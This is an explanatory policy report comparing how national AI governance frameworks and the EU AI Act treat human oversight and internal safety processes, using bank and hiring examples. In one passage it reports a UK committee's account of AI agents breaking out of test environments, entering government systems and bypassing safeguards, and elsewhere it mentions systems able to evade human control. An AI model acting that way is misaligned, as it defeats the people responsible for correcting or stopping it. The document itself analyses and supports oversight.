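# Human oversight and internal safety processes as principles in national AI governance frameworks

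## What the two principles mean and which frameworks include them

A national AI framework is one or more documents in which a government sets out how it wants organisations to build and use artificial intelligence and which public bodies will supervise them. Most frameworks rest on a short list of principles, such as fairness, transparency and safety, which some governments back with laws and others leave as guidance. One proposal is that every list should include human oversight and robust internal processes. Human oversight means that people can understand, correct and stop an AI system. Robust internal processes mean that the organisations that build or use the system manage its risks in an orderly way, put named people in charge and keep records.

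The *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), written by a committee appointed by India's electronics and IT ministry, are a fairly typical framework. They contain seven principles (called sutras), recommendations on six topics, an action plan, and practical advice for companies and regulators. The committee saw no need for a separate AI law at this stage. The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) is built around five principles, which ministers asked existing regulators to apply in their own sectors.

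Governments borrow heavily from one another's AI principles and from international and sector-specific lists. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted the first intergovernmental list in 2019, and the UK government said its five principles build on that list. India's committee adapted its sutras, or principles, from a report on the financial sector commissioned by the country's central bank.

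### Principles, rules, obligations and standards

A principle states in general terms what AI developers and deployers should achieve or have in place, but not exactly how. "AI systems should treat people fairly" is a principle. A rule specifies conduct, such as "a loan officer must review every refusal within five working days." An obligation is a duty that an authority or court can enforce against a named party.

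"Rule" describes how precise a statement is, and "obligation" describes whether anyone can enforce it. A voluntary code can therefore contain precise rules that no court will apply, and a statute can impose an obligation in very broad words. A technical standard is a detailed specification, usually from a standards body, of how to do or measure something. Organisations follow it by choice unless a law or contract makes it compulsory. The UK government expected regulators to use standards to add detail to its principles, for instance as a benchmark for whether a system performs safely.

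Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act of 2022 shows how these layers can fit together. The Government of Canada's *Canada Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Companion document)* (2023) listed principles that would guide the obligations for "high-impact" systems and left the specific requirements to later regulations. HR Insider's *ISED Releases Companion to Proposed AI Law* noted that neither the bill nor the companion document specified which measures businesses would have to take. According to KYE Protocol's compliance summary, *AIDA*, the bill lapsed when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025, so the principles never became obligations.

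The principles in the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which ministers revised in 2024, are not legally binding. Governments make a political commitment to do their best to follow them.

### Who does what: a bank and its loan-screening system

Suppose a bank buys a system that screens loan applications. The software company that built it is the developer, which the EU AI Act calls the "provider". The bank is the deployer, because it uses the system in its work and under its own authority. A bank that builds its own system is both developer and deployer.

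Loan screening is a useful example because mistakes can harm applicants. The Government of Canada listed systems that screen people for credit or employment among those of most interest to it, because they can discriminate and cause economic harm, particularly to women and other historically marginalised groups.

Oversight depends on both companies. The software company decides whether the screen shows the reasons behind a score and whether the system can be suspended. The bank decides who uses that screen, how many files they review in an hour, and whether they may overrule the score without justifying it to a manager. Canadian officials began with developers, who had to design high-impact systems so that the people running them could exercise "meaningful oversight". Singapore's data protection authority, the PDPC, wrote mainly for deployers. Its voluntary *Model Artificial Intelligence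 Governance Framework* (2020), first issued in 2019, gives processing loan applications as one example of what a deploying organisation does.

### Human oversight: three arrangements

Human oversight means that people monitor an AI system and can correct, override or stop it. It differs from contestability, which lets someone affected by a decision, such as a rejected applicant, complain and ask for another look. It also differs from a board's or regulator's oversight of a company, which may not cover any particular AI system. Using the word "oversight" for both causes some confusion when comparing frameworks' lists of principles.

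In the strictest arrangement, usually called "human in the loop", a person must approve each decision. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares this person to a gate that every decision must pass through. At a bank, for example, the system produces a score and a recommendation, and a loan officer has to sign before the decision takes effect. The officer is still a gate even if signing has become pure routine, so the arrangement looks the same on paper whether or not the officer reads the file.

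Under a looser arrangement, "human on the loop" (the PDPC writes "over the loop"), the system decides by default and a person watches and can intervene. Baum and Laux call this person a switch. The bank's system would approve and refuse applications itself, while an officer follows the results and can hold back a letter before it goes out. On one well-known scale of automation, a computer at level five acts if the human approves, and at level six it gives the human a limited time to veto. Baum and Laux argue that this is a change in kind. If the officer is at lunch, an application waits when the officer is a gate, but the decision takes effect when the officer is a switch.

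In the last arrangement, the machine makes individual decisions, while people set limits beforehand and review results afterwards. The bank might cap the size of loan that the system can approve, bar it from using certain data, and check a sample of refusals at the end of each month. Baum and Laux treat the limits and the reviews as separate modes ("anticipatory" and "asynchronous"), but both act on the process rather than on individual cases. A month-end review may improve the system for later customers, but it does not help an applicant wrongly refused earlier that month unless the bank reopens her file.

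Automated safeguards work at speeds too fast for people to monitor. India's committee gave high-velocity algorithmic trading as a case where direct human oversight is ineffective, and suggested circuit breakers, automated checks and built-in constraints instead.

One product can combine all three. Baum and Laux describe a car that changes lanes only after the driver confirms each change, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency faster than any driver could react. Even then, a person may have adjusted the braking thresholds in advance.

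The PDPC advises organisations to choose a level of human involvement by estimating the likelihood and severity of harm, then considering whether the harm is reversible and whether human involvement is feasible. For an online shop that recommends food products, severity is low, and the PDPC concludes that no human intervention is needed, an approach it calls "human-out-of-the-loop". The shop still reviews from time to time whether this remains the right choice, which makes its approach similar to the arrangement of limits and later review. This counts as human oversight if the term is read broadly, and that reading seems right as long as the reviewers can change or stop the system.

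In all of these arrangements, the person needs more than the right position. Baum and Laux stress that they also need the ability, information and authority to make a difference.

### Internal processes and their usual parts

Internal processes are an organisation's own arrangements for managing AI risk. The one-page PDPC's *Responsible AI Made Easy for Organisations* (2020) boils them down to clear roles, standard procedures for monitoring and managing risks, and staff training. Fuller accounts add more. Put together, and applied to the bank, the usual parts are these:

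- Assigned responsibility. A named manager answers for the loan-screening system, with the training and resources to do the job, and senior management takes part.
- Risk assessment before use. Staff work out whom the system could harm, how badly, and what would reduce the danger.
- Testing and monitoring. The bank checks the system before launch and keeps checking, because its performance can change as the applicants do.
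- Reporting and incident handling. Problems reach someone senior enough to act, and a response plan exists for when precautions fail.
- Records. The bank can reconstruct which data and which decisions went into the system, and show this to an auditor or regulator.
- Channels for raising concerns. Staff and customers can report harm without fear of retaliation.
- Periodic review of the arrangements themselves, including a proper handover when key people leave.

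None of this is specific to AI, and the PDPC encouraged organisations to fit AI into their existing risk management. One of its examples is the payments company Mastercard, which gives each proposed AI project an initial risk score. High-risk projects go to a Governance Council, whose members include the chief data, privacy and information security officers, while low-risk projects proceed to model development without that review. A project that is scored too low therefore never reaches the people best placed to notice the mistake.

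The two principles overlap. The PDPC makes deciding how much human involvement a system needs one of the tasks of internal governance, so a bank with poor internal processes will probably choose its form of oversight badly, or never consciously choose one. Some authorities merge the two. Mondaq's *New Framework for Canadian AI Governance* summarises principles from Ontario's privacy and human rights commissions that put "robust internal governance frameworks" and a meaningful human in the loop under the single heading of accountability. The case for keeping them separate is that each can exist without the other. For example, a bank might keep excellent records of a system that no employee can stop, or let loan officers overrule bad scores without tracking how often they do so.

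### How the main lists treat the two ideas

The table compares the official texts of seven lists of principles, with separate rows for the two versions of the OECD list. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) presents the EU list, which an expert group wrote. Its "requirements" count as principles here. The Australian entry is the Australian Government's *Australia’s AI Ethics Principles* (2019).

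| List | Human oversight | Internal processes |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 text (five principles) | Part of "human-centred values and fairness", as "capacity for human determination" | Part of "robustness, security and safety": traceability and risk management |
| OECD, 2024 revision (five principles) | Part of the principle on the rule of law and human rights; the ability to override a system is part of "robustness, security and safety" | Part of "accountability": traceability and risk management |
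| European Commission expert group, 2019 (seven requirements) | Principle of its own: "human agency and oversight" | Part of "accountability": responsibility mechanisms and auditability |
| PDPC, Singapore, 2019 and 2020 (two principles, four areas of guidance) | Area of guidance of its own, not a principle | Area of guidance of its own, not a principle |
| Australian Government, 2019 (eight principles) | Part of "accountability" | Part of "accountability" (identifiable responsible people) and of "reliability and safety" (testing, monitoring, risk management) |
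| UK government, 2023 (five principles) | Absent | Principle of its own: "accountability and governance" |
| Government of Canada, lapsed bill of 2022 (six principles) | Principle of its own, together with monitoring | Part of "accountability" |
| *India AI Governance Guidelines*, 2025 (seven principles) | Part of "People First" | Part of "accountability", mainly as assigned responsibility |

No list in the table includes both ideas as separate principles. Singapore's comes closest, with a full chapter of guidance on each, but its two principles are that AI decisions should be explainable, transparent and fair, and that AI should be "human-centric". Civil Service College's *Governing AI*, from the Singapore government's training school, explains "human-centric" as technically safe *or* equipped with appropriate human intervention. On that reading, a sufficiently safe system would not need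 human intervention. In May 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority released version 1.5 of a separate framework for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Global Biz Outlook's *Singapore Strengthens AI Governance with New Agentic AI Framework Update* (2026) lists human oversight among the subjects of the update.

The OECD also moved towards both ideas, but within its five existing principles. In 2019 it asked for a "capacity for human determination", which was vague. In 2024 ministers replaced that phrase with "human agency and oversight" and added that people should be able to override, repair or retire a system that risks causing undue harm. They also moved risk management from the principle on robustness to the one on accountability, which had previously been a single sentence. This made risk management something an organisation has to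 answer for, rather than a property of sound technology.

Secondary summaries of these lists can be inaccurate. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Examples of international principles* lists Australia's eighth principle as "Accountability and human oversight", but the official heading is "Accountability", with human oversight mentioned in the sentence beneath. The Australian list is no longer the current guidance. In October 2025 the government published a Guidance for AI Adoption with six practices, which it describes as an evolution of the earlier principles.

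A framework's headings are a poor guide to how much human oversight it calls for. Australia mentions human oversight only within another principle, but states plainly that it "should be enabled". Singapore devotes a chapter to human involvement but accepts that the right amount may be none. India's committee wrote that humans should have "final control" over AI systems "as far as possible", and elsewhere recommended requiring oversight in sensitive sectors. The government's own summary, the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), replaces "final control" with the weaker "meaningful control".

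The British list is the only one in the table that makes the way organisations govern their AI a separate principle, and the only one that omits human oversight in any form. Its "accountability and governance" principle covers clear lines of accountability, documentation of key decisions, impact assessments, and audits where appropriate. The definition mentions oversight, but of "the supply and use of AI systems", which concerns how organisations run themselves. None of the five definitions calls for a person who can step in and stop a system. The closest is "contestability and redress", which gives people a way to challenge a harmful decision, but helps the bank's rejected applicant only after the refusal. The government's consultation asked what, if anything, was missing from the principles, which left room to correct the omission.

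## The case for adding both principles

The argument for adding human oversight and internal processes to a national list of principles has four premises:

1. Principles such as safety and fairness describe outcomes without saying who must bring them about.
2. Some harms appear only once a system is in use, so somebody must be able to step in at that point.
3. Developers know the most about the risks of their systems, but commercial pressure pushes them to release quickly.
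4. Outsiders cannot check conduct that leaves no record.

If all four are true, a list that contains only outcomes does not provide for a person who can intervene when a system goes wrong, or for an organisation that looks for risks methodically and records what it finds.

### The four premises

The bank with the loan-screening system shows how an outcome can become no one's responsibility. The bank and the software company may both support fairness while each assumes that the other is checking for bias. The bank bought a finished product, and the software company never sees the applicants. Glenster (2023) complained in *Written evidence for the Office for Artificial Intelligence* that the British principles were so vague that fairness might not include a commitment to avoid discriminatory results. She also objected that regulators could choose which principles applied to their sector.

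The proposed principles would also be too vague on their own. "Humans should oversee AI" does not specify which humans, so it would be no more useful than "AI should be fair". The additions help only if the text under each heading assigns responsibility. For example, it could make the developer responsible for building a way to suspend the system and the deployer responsible for appointing someone to use it.

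The premise that harm can arise in use is easier to defend. A loan model that worked well on last year's applicants can misjudge this year's if a recession changes who applies, and no test before launch would reveal that. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), noted that AI systems are opaque and that people often do not know when one affects them. Errors can therefore continue for some time before anybody complains, and they can affect many people because the systems are fast and widely used. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), pointed to recent incidents in which AI agents broke out of test environments, got into government systems and bypassed safeguards.

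All of this supports having somebody who can stop a system much more than it supports having a person approve every decision. A loan officer who reads files one at a time may find nothing wrong with any of them, even though the system refuses women more often than men with similar finances. To see that pattern, somebody at the bank has to compile and read statistics covering hundreds of files.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights observed that the organisations deploying AI often have less power and fewer resources than the companies that build it, and are not in the best position to identify risks. This is probably true of most risks, though not all, since a bank knows its own customers better than the company that supplies its software. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project on AI in policing and justice, told the committee that weak British regulation lets innovation and financial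 priorities come first. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs on 30 November that his conversations with leading AI companies had revealed concern about the acceleration of AI and a belief that intervention was needed (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, partial transcript).

Commercial pressure is not an obvious reason for *internal* processes, because a company in a hurry can rush its own risk assessment. That may suggest that outsiders should do the assessment. Supporters of internal processes can reply that the engineers who chose the data and ran the tests have necessary knowledge that outsiders lack. On this view, the practical course is to require the company to do the assessment and have someone else check it.

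Checking a decision depends on records. Suppose an applicant suspects discrimination a year after the bank refused her. If the bank cannot say which version of the model scored her, or whether anyone reviewed the result, neither she nor a regulator can establish what happened. *Written evidence (RAI0087) submitted to the Joint Committee on Human Rights* proposes a "reverse burden of proof" in cases of algorithmic discrimination, which would give organisations a strong motive to keep records. The bank would then have to show that it had not discriminated, which would be hard to do without them.

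Records are of limited use if outsiders have no right to see them. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, told the Prime Minister that the AI company Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's published evidence on how it uses AI to keep AI safe. The argument for internal processes therefore leads to one for external assurance, meaning checks by a regulator, auditor or other outside body.

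### Why supporters want the two together

An overseer needs training, time and authority, and cannot supply any of them herself. Suppose the bank expects its loan officer to clear 40 files an hour. She has 90 seconds for each, which is enough to read the score but not to compare it with the applicant's accounts. If she must write a justification only when she departs from the score, agreeing with it is easier. If nobody has shown her which kinds of applicant the model handles badly, she does not know which files need more time. Her manager controls the workload, the paperwork and the training, so a human oversight principle that dealt only with her role would miss most of what determines how well she performs it.

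Internal processes can also fail without human oversight. The bank might monitor its system well, and its monthly report might show that refusals doubled in one district after a software update. But if the report goes to a committee that next meets in six weeks, and nobody on the loan desk is allowed to suspend the system before then, the problem will continue even though the bank has documented it. The bank needs a named person with the authority to switch the system off and, preferably, some assurance that doing so will not end their career.

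Including both principles also helps divide responsibility between companies. A framework with only human oversight would place most of its demands on deployers, because they employ the people who watch the system. A company that sells lending software to a bank could then treat the bank's loan officer as the safeguard and put less effort into its own testing. If something went wrong, it could say that a human had approved the decision. Requiring developers to have internal safety processes makes it harder for them to shift responsibility in this way.

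Some international bodies already ask for both. According to CADE's *UN rights office calls for stronger human rights checks on AI systems*, the UN human rights office recommended meaningful human oversight of the AI that governments use, and human rights due diligence by companies throughout the supply chain, including developers and deployers. Due diligence here means investigating what harm a system could do and acting on the findings, which overlaps substantially with internal safety processes.

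A government could put everything above under "accountability" and lose nothing in substance, so the argument for giving the two ideas their own headings is a practical one. British ministers, for example, asked a number of regulators to publish their strategic approach to AI by the end of April 2024. A regulator working through the five British headings had no particular reason to consider whether the people overseeing AI in its sector had enough time or authority.

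### The UK consultation of 2023

The British consultation is a useful test of demand for these additions because question 6 asked what was missing from the five principles. The UK government received 409 written responses to its 33 questions and consulted a further 364 people through roundtables, workshops and meetings. It published a summary and its reply in February 2024.

Over half of respondents agreed that the principles would cover the key risks of AI "when implemented effectively". Somebody who liked the principles but expected regulators to neglect them could still have agreed, so the result is a poor measure of confidence in the framework as a whole. Respondents also asked for explicit mention of human rights, operational resilience, data quality, international alignment, systemic risks and wider social effects, sustainability, and education and literacy.

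Human oversight is not among these main additions. Officials did record one related suggestion from respondents under transparency, "human alternatives to automated processing". This would let the bank's customer ask for a person to decide her application instead of the system, which is different from having someone supervise the system. Respondents to a consultation are not a representative sample, and a summary of 409 documents will leave things out, but the summary does not support the idea that respondents in general saw human oversight as the obvious omission.

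The responses support the proposal more strongly on other points. Most respondents who addressed the question thought that existing ways to contest or get redress for AI-related harms were inadequate, because the harms are hard to identify and litigation is expensive. This weakens the suggestion that the British principle of "contestability and redress" could replace human oversight. If a rejected applicant has little chance of overturning a bad decision afterwards, it matters more that somebody at the bank can catch it first.

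Most respondents also agreed that a statutory duty on regulators to have "due regard" to the principles would strengthen the framework, though nearly a quarter said regulators would need more resources and capability to carry it out. Around a third wanted further targeted legislation. Some called for an AI act or a new regulator, while others warned that a rushed duty could disrupt regulation and innovation.

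In a June 2023 submission on behalf of the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy at Cambridge, Glenster called it "concerning" that none of the five principles referred to human-centric AI or to the role of humans in overseeing it. She wanted human-centric values to govern the framework, but did not specify what an overseer should be able to do or who should appoint one.

Her proposals on internal processes were far more detailed. Organisations that build or use AI would have to publish risk assessments, which members of the public and civil rights groups could challenge with the relevant regulator. Regulators would have a duty to review the assessments and to issue guidance to named organisations whose work was inadequate. They could require organisations to explain their safeguards, and fine those that failed to comply. Parliament would put the principles themselves into law. Glenster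 thought that a mere duty to have regard to them would become a tick-box exercise. She also thought that harmful systems would already be in use by the time ministers had evaluated the principles and legislated, and noted that the framework contained no mechanism for banning or suppressing a harmful system after its release.

This imbalance is fairly typical. It is easy to say that humans should oversee AI, but describing good oversight across banking, medicine and policing is much harder than writing a risk assessment procedure.

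The government kept its five principles unchanged. It saw no need to add human rights, democracy, the rule of law or sustainability, since regulators must already follow laws that protect them, and it considered operational resilience part of "safety, security and robustness". A human oversight principle could still add to existing law. Data protection law gives people specific safeguards when a solely automated decision significantly affects them, but the word "solely" is open to dispute. A bank could argue that the safeguards don't cover a loan refusal once an officer has signed it, even if she didn't read the file.

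Ministers were more receptive to internal processes, at least for a few companies. According to the same document, they were exploring binding measures for developers of highly capable general-purpose AI, including duties on risk management, accountability and corporate governance, but wanted to understand the risks better before legislating. In the King's Speech of July 2024, a new government promised to seek legislation on the most powerful models, but no dedicated AI bill had appeared by September 2026, as Rijo (2026) noted in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*.

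### The Joint Committee's report of September 2026

The Joint Committee on Human Rights consists of six MPs and six peers from several parties. It opened its inquiry in July 2025 to find out whether existing law was enough to protect human rights from AI. It received more than 70 written submissions and held ten sessions of oral evidence from witnesses including academics, campaigners, regulators, large technology firms and the minister for AI. In its report, published on 14 September 2026, the committee concluded that existing protections were "patchy and confused".

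The committee gave examples of harm from systems already in use. Some profiled prisoners in ways that disproportionately affected Black and minority ethnic people, and others flagged workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. In both cases a person, such as a prison officer or a manager, received the output and could in theory have questioned it, but this did not prevent the harm.

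The committee drew the same conclusion about the law. In a news release, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), it said that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not enough to count as meaningful involvement. It wanted Parliament to clarify and strengthen the data protection rules on automated decisions to reflect this. The bank would then need more than a signature to show that a human had meaningfully taken part in the decision.

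This finding supports a demanding human oversight principle over a loose one. A government that added only "keep a human in the loop" to its list would be adopting the arrangement that the committee found insufficient.

British laws that could apply to AI mainly do so at the point of deployment, so responsibility falls on the organisations using a system instead of those that designed it. The committee found that large technology companies have "far too much freedom" to pass liability on to deployers. The software company might, for instance, sell its loan screen on terms that make the bank answerable for every decision, although the bank cannot inspect the training data or retrain the model. The bank's main remaining precaution is to have staff watch the output. The committee concluded that responsibility for preventing harm should lie with those best able to prevent it.

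The committee proposed a duty of due diligence at every stage of the supply chain. Anyone designing, developing or deploying an AI system would have to do what was necessary to prevent an unacceptable risk to human rights, with requirements that depended on their role and the gravity of the risk. This duty resembles an internal process principle made mandatory. It also addresses the problem of two companies each relying on the other, because each would have its own duties. The committee suggested the EU's AI Act as a possible starting point for working out the scope of these duties.

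The wider AI bill that the committee proposed would contain several other parts:

- Risk levels, with lighter requirements for uses such as shopping and planning social events.
- Prior approval for systems that pose a high risk to human rights.
- A duty to disclose when and how organisations use AI that can significantly affect people.
- Bans on some uses, such as subliminal techniques and the inappropriate use of biometric data, with a public consultation on the details.
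- A single independent regulator, with the power to write codes of practice and punish wrongdoing.

According to Rijo, the committee preferred to put broad principles in the statute and details in codes that officials could update more quickly. It also wanted a regulator that could act when an organisation ignored the principles.

One of the proposed bans takes human oversight to its limit by barring companies from building systems that nobody could correct or stop. The committee would prohibit the development of very powerful AI systems that risk widespread and very serious harm, including those with "the capacity to evade effective human control". Rijo quotes the committee's examples, artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, which are systems that match or far exceed human abilities across most tasks. A day after the report came out, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence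 ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that more than 70 MPs and peers had asked the Prime Minister to support a superintelligence ban proposed by Alex Sobel, the committee's chair. The government said this was not the right approach.

The report is strong evidence that British law has gaps and that AI systems harm people despite existing safeguards, but weaker evidence that the proposed remedy would work. Witnesses can describe a system that flagged the wrong workers, but they cannot easily show that a better-trained manager or a more careful risk assessment would have prevented the error. Showing that requires experiments with human overseers and comparisons between organisations.

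### The government's response so far

The government had two months, until 14 November 2026, to reply. Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), posted on 1 December, noted that no response had appeared.

On 18 November a second committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, reached similar conclusions about the most advanced models. It identified ten gaps in the UK's arrangements for AI safety. Several concern what happens inside companies, including weak controls on training and on the internal use of unreleased models, no requirement for safety evidence before release, no mandatory reporting of incidents, and too little protection for whistleblowers. Others concern outside intervention, such as the lack of any power to restrict or halt deployment. The government's AI Security Institute tests advanced models, but it is not a regulator and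 relies on companies' voluntary cooperation. The committee warned that this arrangement does not guarantee action when a company and the public authorities disagree about whether a model is safe.

Then, on 30 November, Prime Minister Burnham called on nations to rally behind a "core principle" that humans must always retain control over AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He proposed four guardrails for an international agreement, which he hopes to reach during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The first is that AI does what people want, and that they can tell when it is going wrong and step in. The others are openness about risks, with quick reporting of incidents; independent checks on how developers manage those risks; and public confidence that AI is a force for good. He told MPs that the independent experts doing these checks might work inside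 the AI companies.

The immediate cause was a letter from the AI Security Institute. Burnham quoted the Institute's view that AI capabilities could, on the current course, advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The Institute described this view as highly uncertain.

This is a considerable change of emphasis for a country whose list of principles left out human oversight, but it is narrower than it sounds. The announcement concerned advanced AI and international agreement, and included neither a change to the five domestic principles nor an AI bill. Burnham asked the companies to be transparent and to work with the institute, but did not announce a duty to do so. In his first guardrail, he called for people who can step in, but did not say whether the developer, the deployer or the state must provide them. Internal processes appear only indirectly, as something for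 independent experts to check. The announcement would not change how a bank supervises its loan-screening system.

The ten signatories of the joint letter included the head of the Cambridge centre that had raised the missing principle in 2023. They demanded an AI bill with mandatory obligations throughout a system's life, bans on technologies incompatible with human rights, an independent regulator, ratification of the Council of Europe's convention on AI, and no exemptions that would weaken people's protection, but they did not ask for another principle.

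## How a human oversight principle becomes a legal duty

To turn the principle that humans should oversee AI into a duty that an inspector can enforce, a legislator has to decide which systems it covers, who must act, what the overseer must be able to do, and what will count as proof. The EU has answered these questions in the most detail, although Korea's AI law also requires people to supervise "high-impact" systems.

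Suppose a retailer receives 3,000 applications for 50 warehouse jobs and buys software that reads each CV, scores it out of 100 and ranks the candidates. A recruiter invites the top 200 to interview and rejects the rest. The software company is the developer and the retailer is the deployer. Under the human oversight principle, a person should be able to catch the software's mistakes before an applicant loses a fair chance at a job.

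### Which systems and which companies

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, on human oversight, applies only to high-risk systems. The Act lists high-risk uses, and the European Commission's public overview, *AI Act*, gives CV-sorting software as an example. A system with a listed use can fall outside the high-risk category if it performs only a narrow procedural task, such as converting CVs into a common format. This exception does not cover tools that profile people, which includes scoring candidates on their work history.

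Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), the retailer could not avoid the high-risk classification by arguing that its recruiter makes the decisions and the tool only advises. The law firm Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems* explains that human involvement does not change a system's intended purpose or area of use, so it does not affect the classification. Another firm's summary, Hayes Solicitors' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidelines on High-Risk AI*, gives the example of a tool that ranks job applications, which stays high-risk even if an HR manager signs off on the final hire.

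The list still leaves some doubtful cases. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) cites a study in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 AI uses. The study dates from March 2023, before the Act was final, so the share may be different now. The paper's own example is an AI agent that trains employees on the job, which may or may not count as vocational training.

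The Act requires the developer to make oversight possible and the deployer to provide the people. But a deployer can become a developer without intending to. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), this can happen when an organisation creates an agent to sift CVs, puts its own brand on somebody else's high-risk system, or substantially modifies one. If the retailer sets up a general-purpose AI agent to sift the applications instead of using the specialist software, it may owe the developer's duties as well as its own.

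### Article 14: what the developer must build

The first paragraph of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The article does not define "effectively", but a hiring tool that sent rejection letters as soon as it had read each CV, with no way for the employer to see or delay them, would surely fail the requirement.

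Under paragraph 2, human oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both in intended use and in any misuse that the developer could reasonably foresee. A recruiter with 3,000 files will be tempted to pick a cut-off score and never look below it, so the developer should plan for that. Oversight matters particularly for risks that remain after the developer has met the Act's other requirements, which *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists as risk management, data governance, technical documentation, record-keeping, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Having a recruiter check the results therefore does not excuse poor testing.

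Under paragraph 3, oversight must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. The developer can build measures into the product where this is technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. For example, the developer could add a screen that shows a random sample of low-scoring CVs and instruct the deployer to have someone read it every week.

Paragraph 4, the core of the article, requires the developer to supply the system in a way that enables overseers to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate".

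(a) *Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies.* The hiring tool might show recruiters a warning that its developer tested it on few CVs from people changing careers, and a chart of the weekly share of women among the top-ranked candidates.

(b) *Remain aware of automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. This is the weakest of the five, because the developer has to help overseers stay aware of the tendency but doesn't have to help them resist it. On a literal reading, a banner stating that scores can be wrong might be enough. A more demanding design would hide the score until the recruiter had recorded her own opinion of the CV.

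(c) *Interpret the output correctly.* A score of 62 means little to a recruiter who does not know whether it measures fit with the job advert or similarity to people the retailer hired before. The screen could show what lowered the score, such as a missing forklift licence.

(d) *Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output.* The recruiter could read a CV without its score, move a candidate onto the shortlist, or withdraw a rejection. Withdrawing a rejection is the hardest to provide for, because it only helps if the retailer has kept the candidate's file and still has a vacancy.

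(e) *Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.* A safe state is fairly obvious for a robot arm, but less so for a hiring tool. Stopping the tool would itself cause harm if it left 1,000 applications unread after the closing date. A sensible design would hold all letters and give the recruiters a plain, unranked list.

Paragraph 5 covers remote biometric identification, such as cameras that match faces in a crowd against a list of names. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. This is the only place where Article 14 specifies a number of people. The check does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in these areas can have very serious consequences, so the exception removes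 some protection where people may need it most. Paragraph 5 does not apply to the hiring tool, so one recruiter is enough to oversee it.

### Article 26: whom the deployer must appoint

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For the retailer, that probably means a recruiter who knows what warehouse work involves, has learned how this tool fails, and can overrule it without asking a manager. Support presumably includes time, but the article sets no maximum number of files per hour or minimum amount of training.

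The retailer must also follow the developer's instructions and monitor the tool. If it has reason to think the tool presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the developer and the market surveillance authority, which is the national regulator. It must tell candidates that it is using the tool on them. If it uses the tool for internal promotions, it must inform the affected workers and their representatives beforehand. Under the Act, a bank meets the monitoring duty by complying with the internal governance rules in EU financial services law.

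Gardhouse and colleagues see a serious gap between the two articles. They argue that the developer must specify oversight measures, but the deployer has no clear duty to carry them out beyond appointing competent people, monitoring passively and suspending a risky system. On this view, the retailer could appoint a well-trained recruiter and never have her read the weekly sample of low-scoring CVs.

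The Act may still require deployers to implement the provider's oversight measures. Deployers must take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to follow the instructions for use, and Article 13 requires those instructions to describe the oversight measures. Article 26 also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider", which suggests that implementation is not optional. But the Act does not state the duty plainly, so a retailer could dispute it until a court rules on the point.

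### What counts as proof

Neither article fully lists the evidence an inspector should accept. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, advises deployers to be able to show how they use, monitor and log each system and how they escalate problems. Its author often meets deployers who think this is the vendor's job.

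For the hiring tool, the retailer might make the following staffing decisions and keep the following records. The Act does not prescribe most of them.

| What the overseer must be able to do | The retailer's staffing decision | Record for an inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Understand and monitor the tool | One named recruiter reviews the ranking statistics every week | Her weekly reports, including what she did about anomalies |
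| Remain aware of automation bias | New recruiters train on CVs that the tool scored badly | Training dates, materials and test results |
| Interpret the score | A recruiter cannot work alone until she can explain sample scores | The developer's instructions and her assessment |
| Overrule the score | Recruiters can change a ranking without a manager's approval | A log of each change, with the name and reason |
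| Stop the tool | Two people on every shift can suspend it | Their written authority and the result of the last practice stop |

Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs that are under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. If a candidate begins to suspect discrimination after eight months, the retailer may already have deleted the logs, perhaps lawfully. A log may also record that the recruiter clicked "reject" but not whether she had opened the CV.

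The numbers can be hard to interpret even when the records are complete. A recruiter who changed none of 3,000 rankings may have had an excellent tool, or she may have stopped checking them. To find out, the retailer could add some CVs with deliberately wrong scores and see whether she notices. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* notes that a checklist takes little effort but can pass oversight that does not work, while an experiment is more informative but takes more work and applies mainly to the setting where it was run.

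### Standards and Commission guidance

Technical standards are supposed to fill in much of this detail. A company that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one that the European Commission requested and then cited in the EU's Official Journal, is presumed to comply with the matching legal requirement. An authority that disagreed would have to show why. Human oversight is one of ten subjects on which the Commission requested standards, according to its *General FAQ*.

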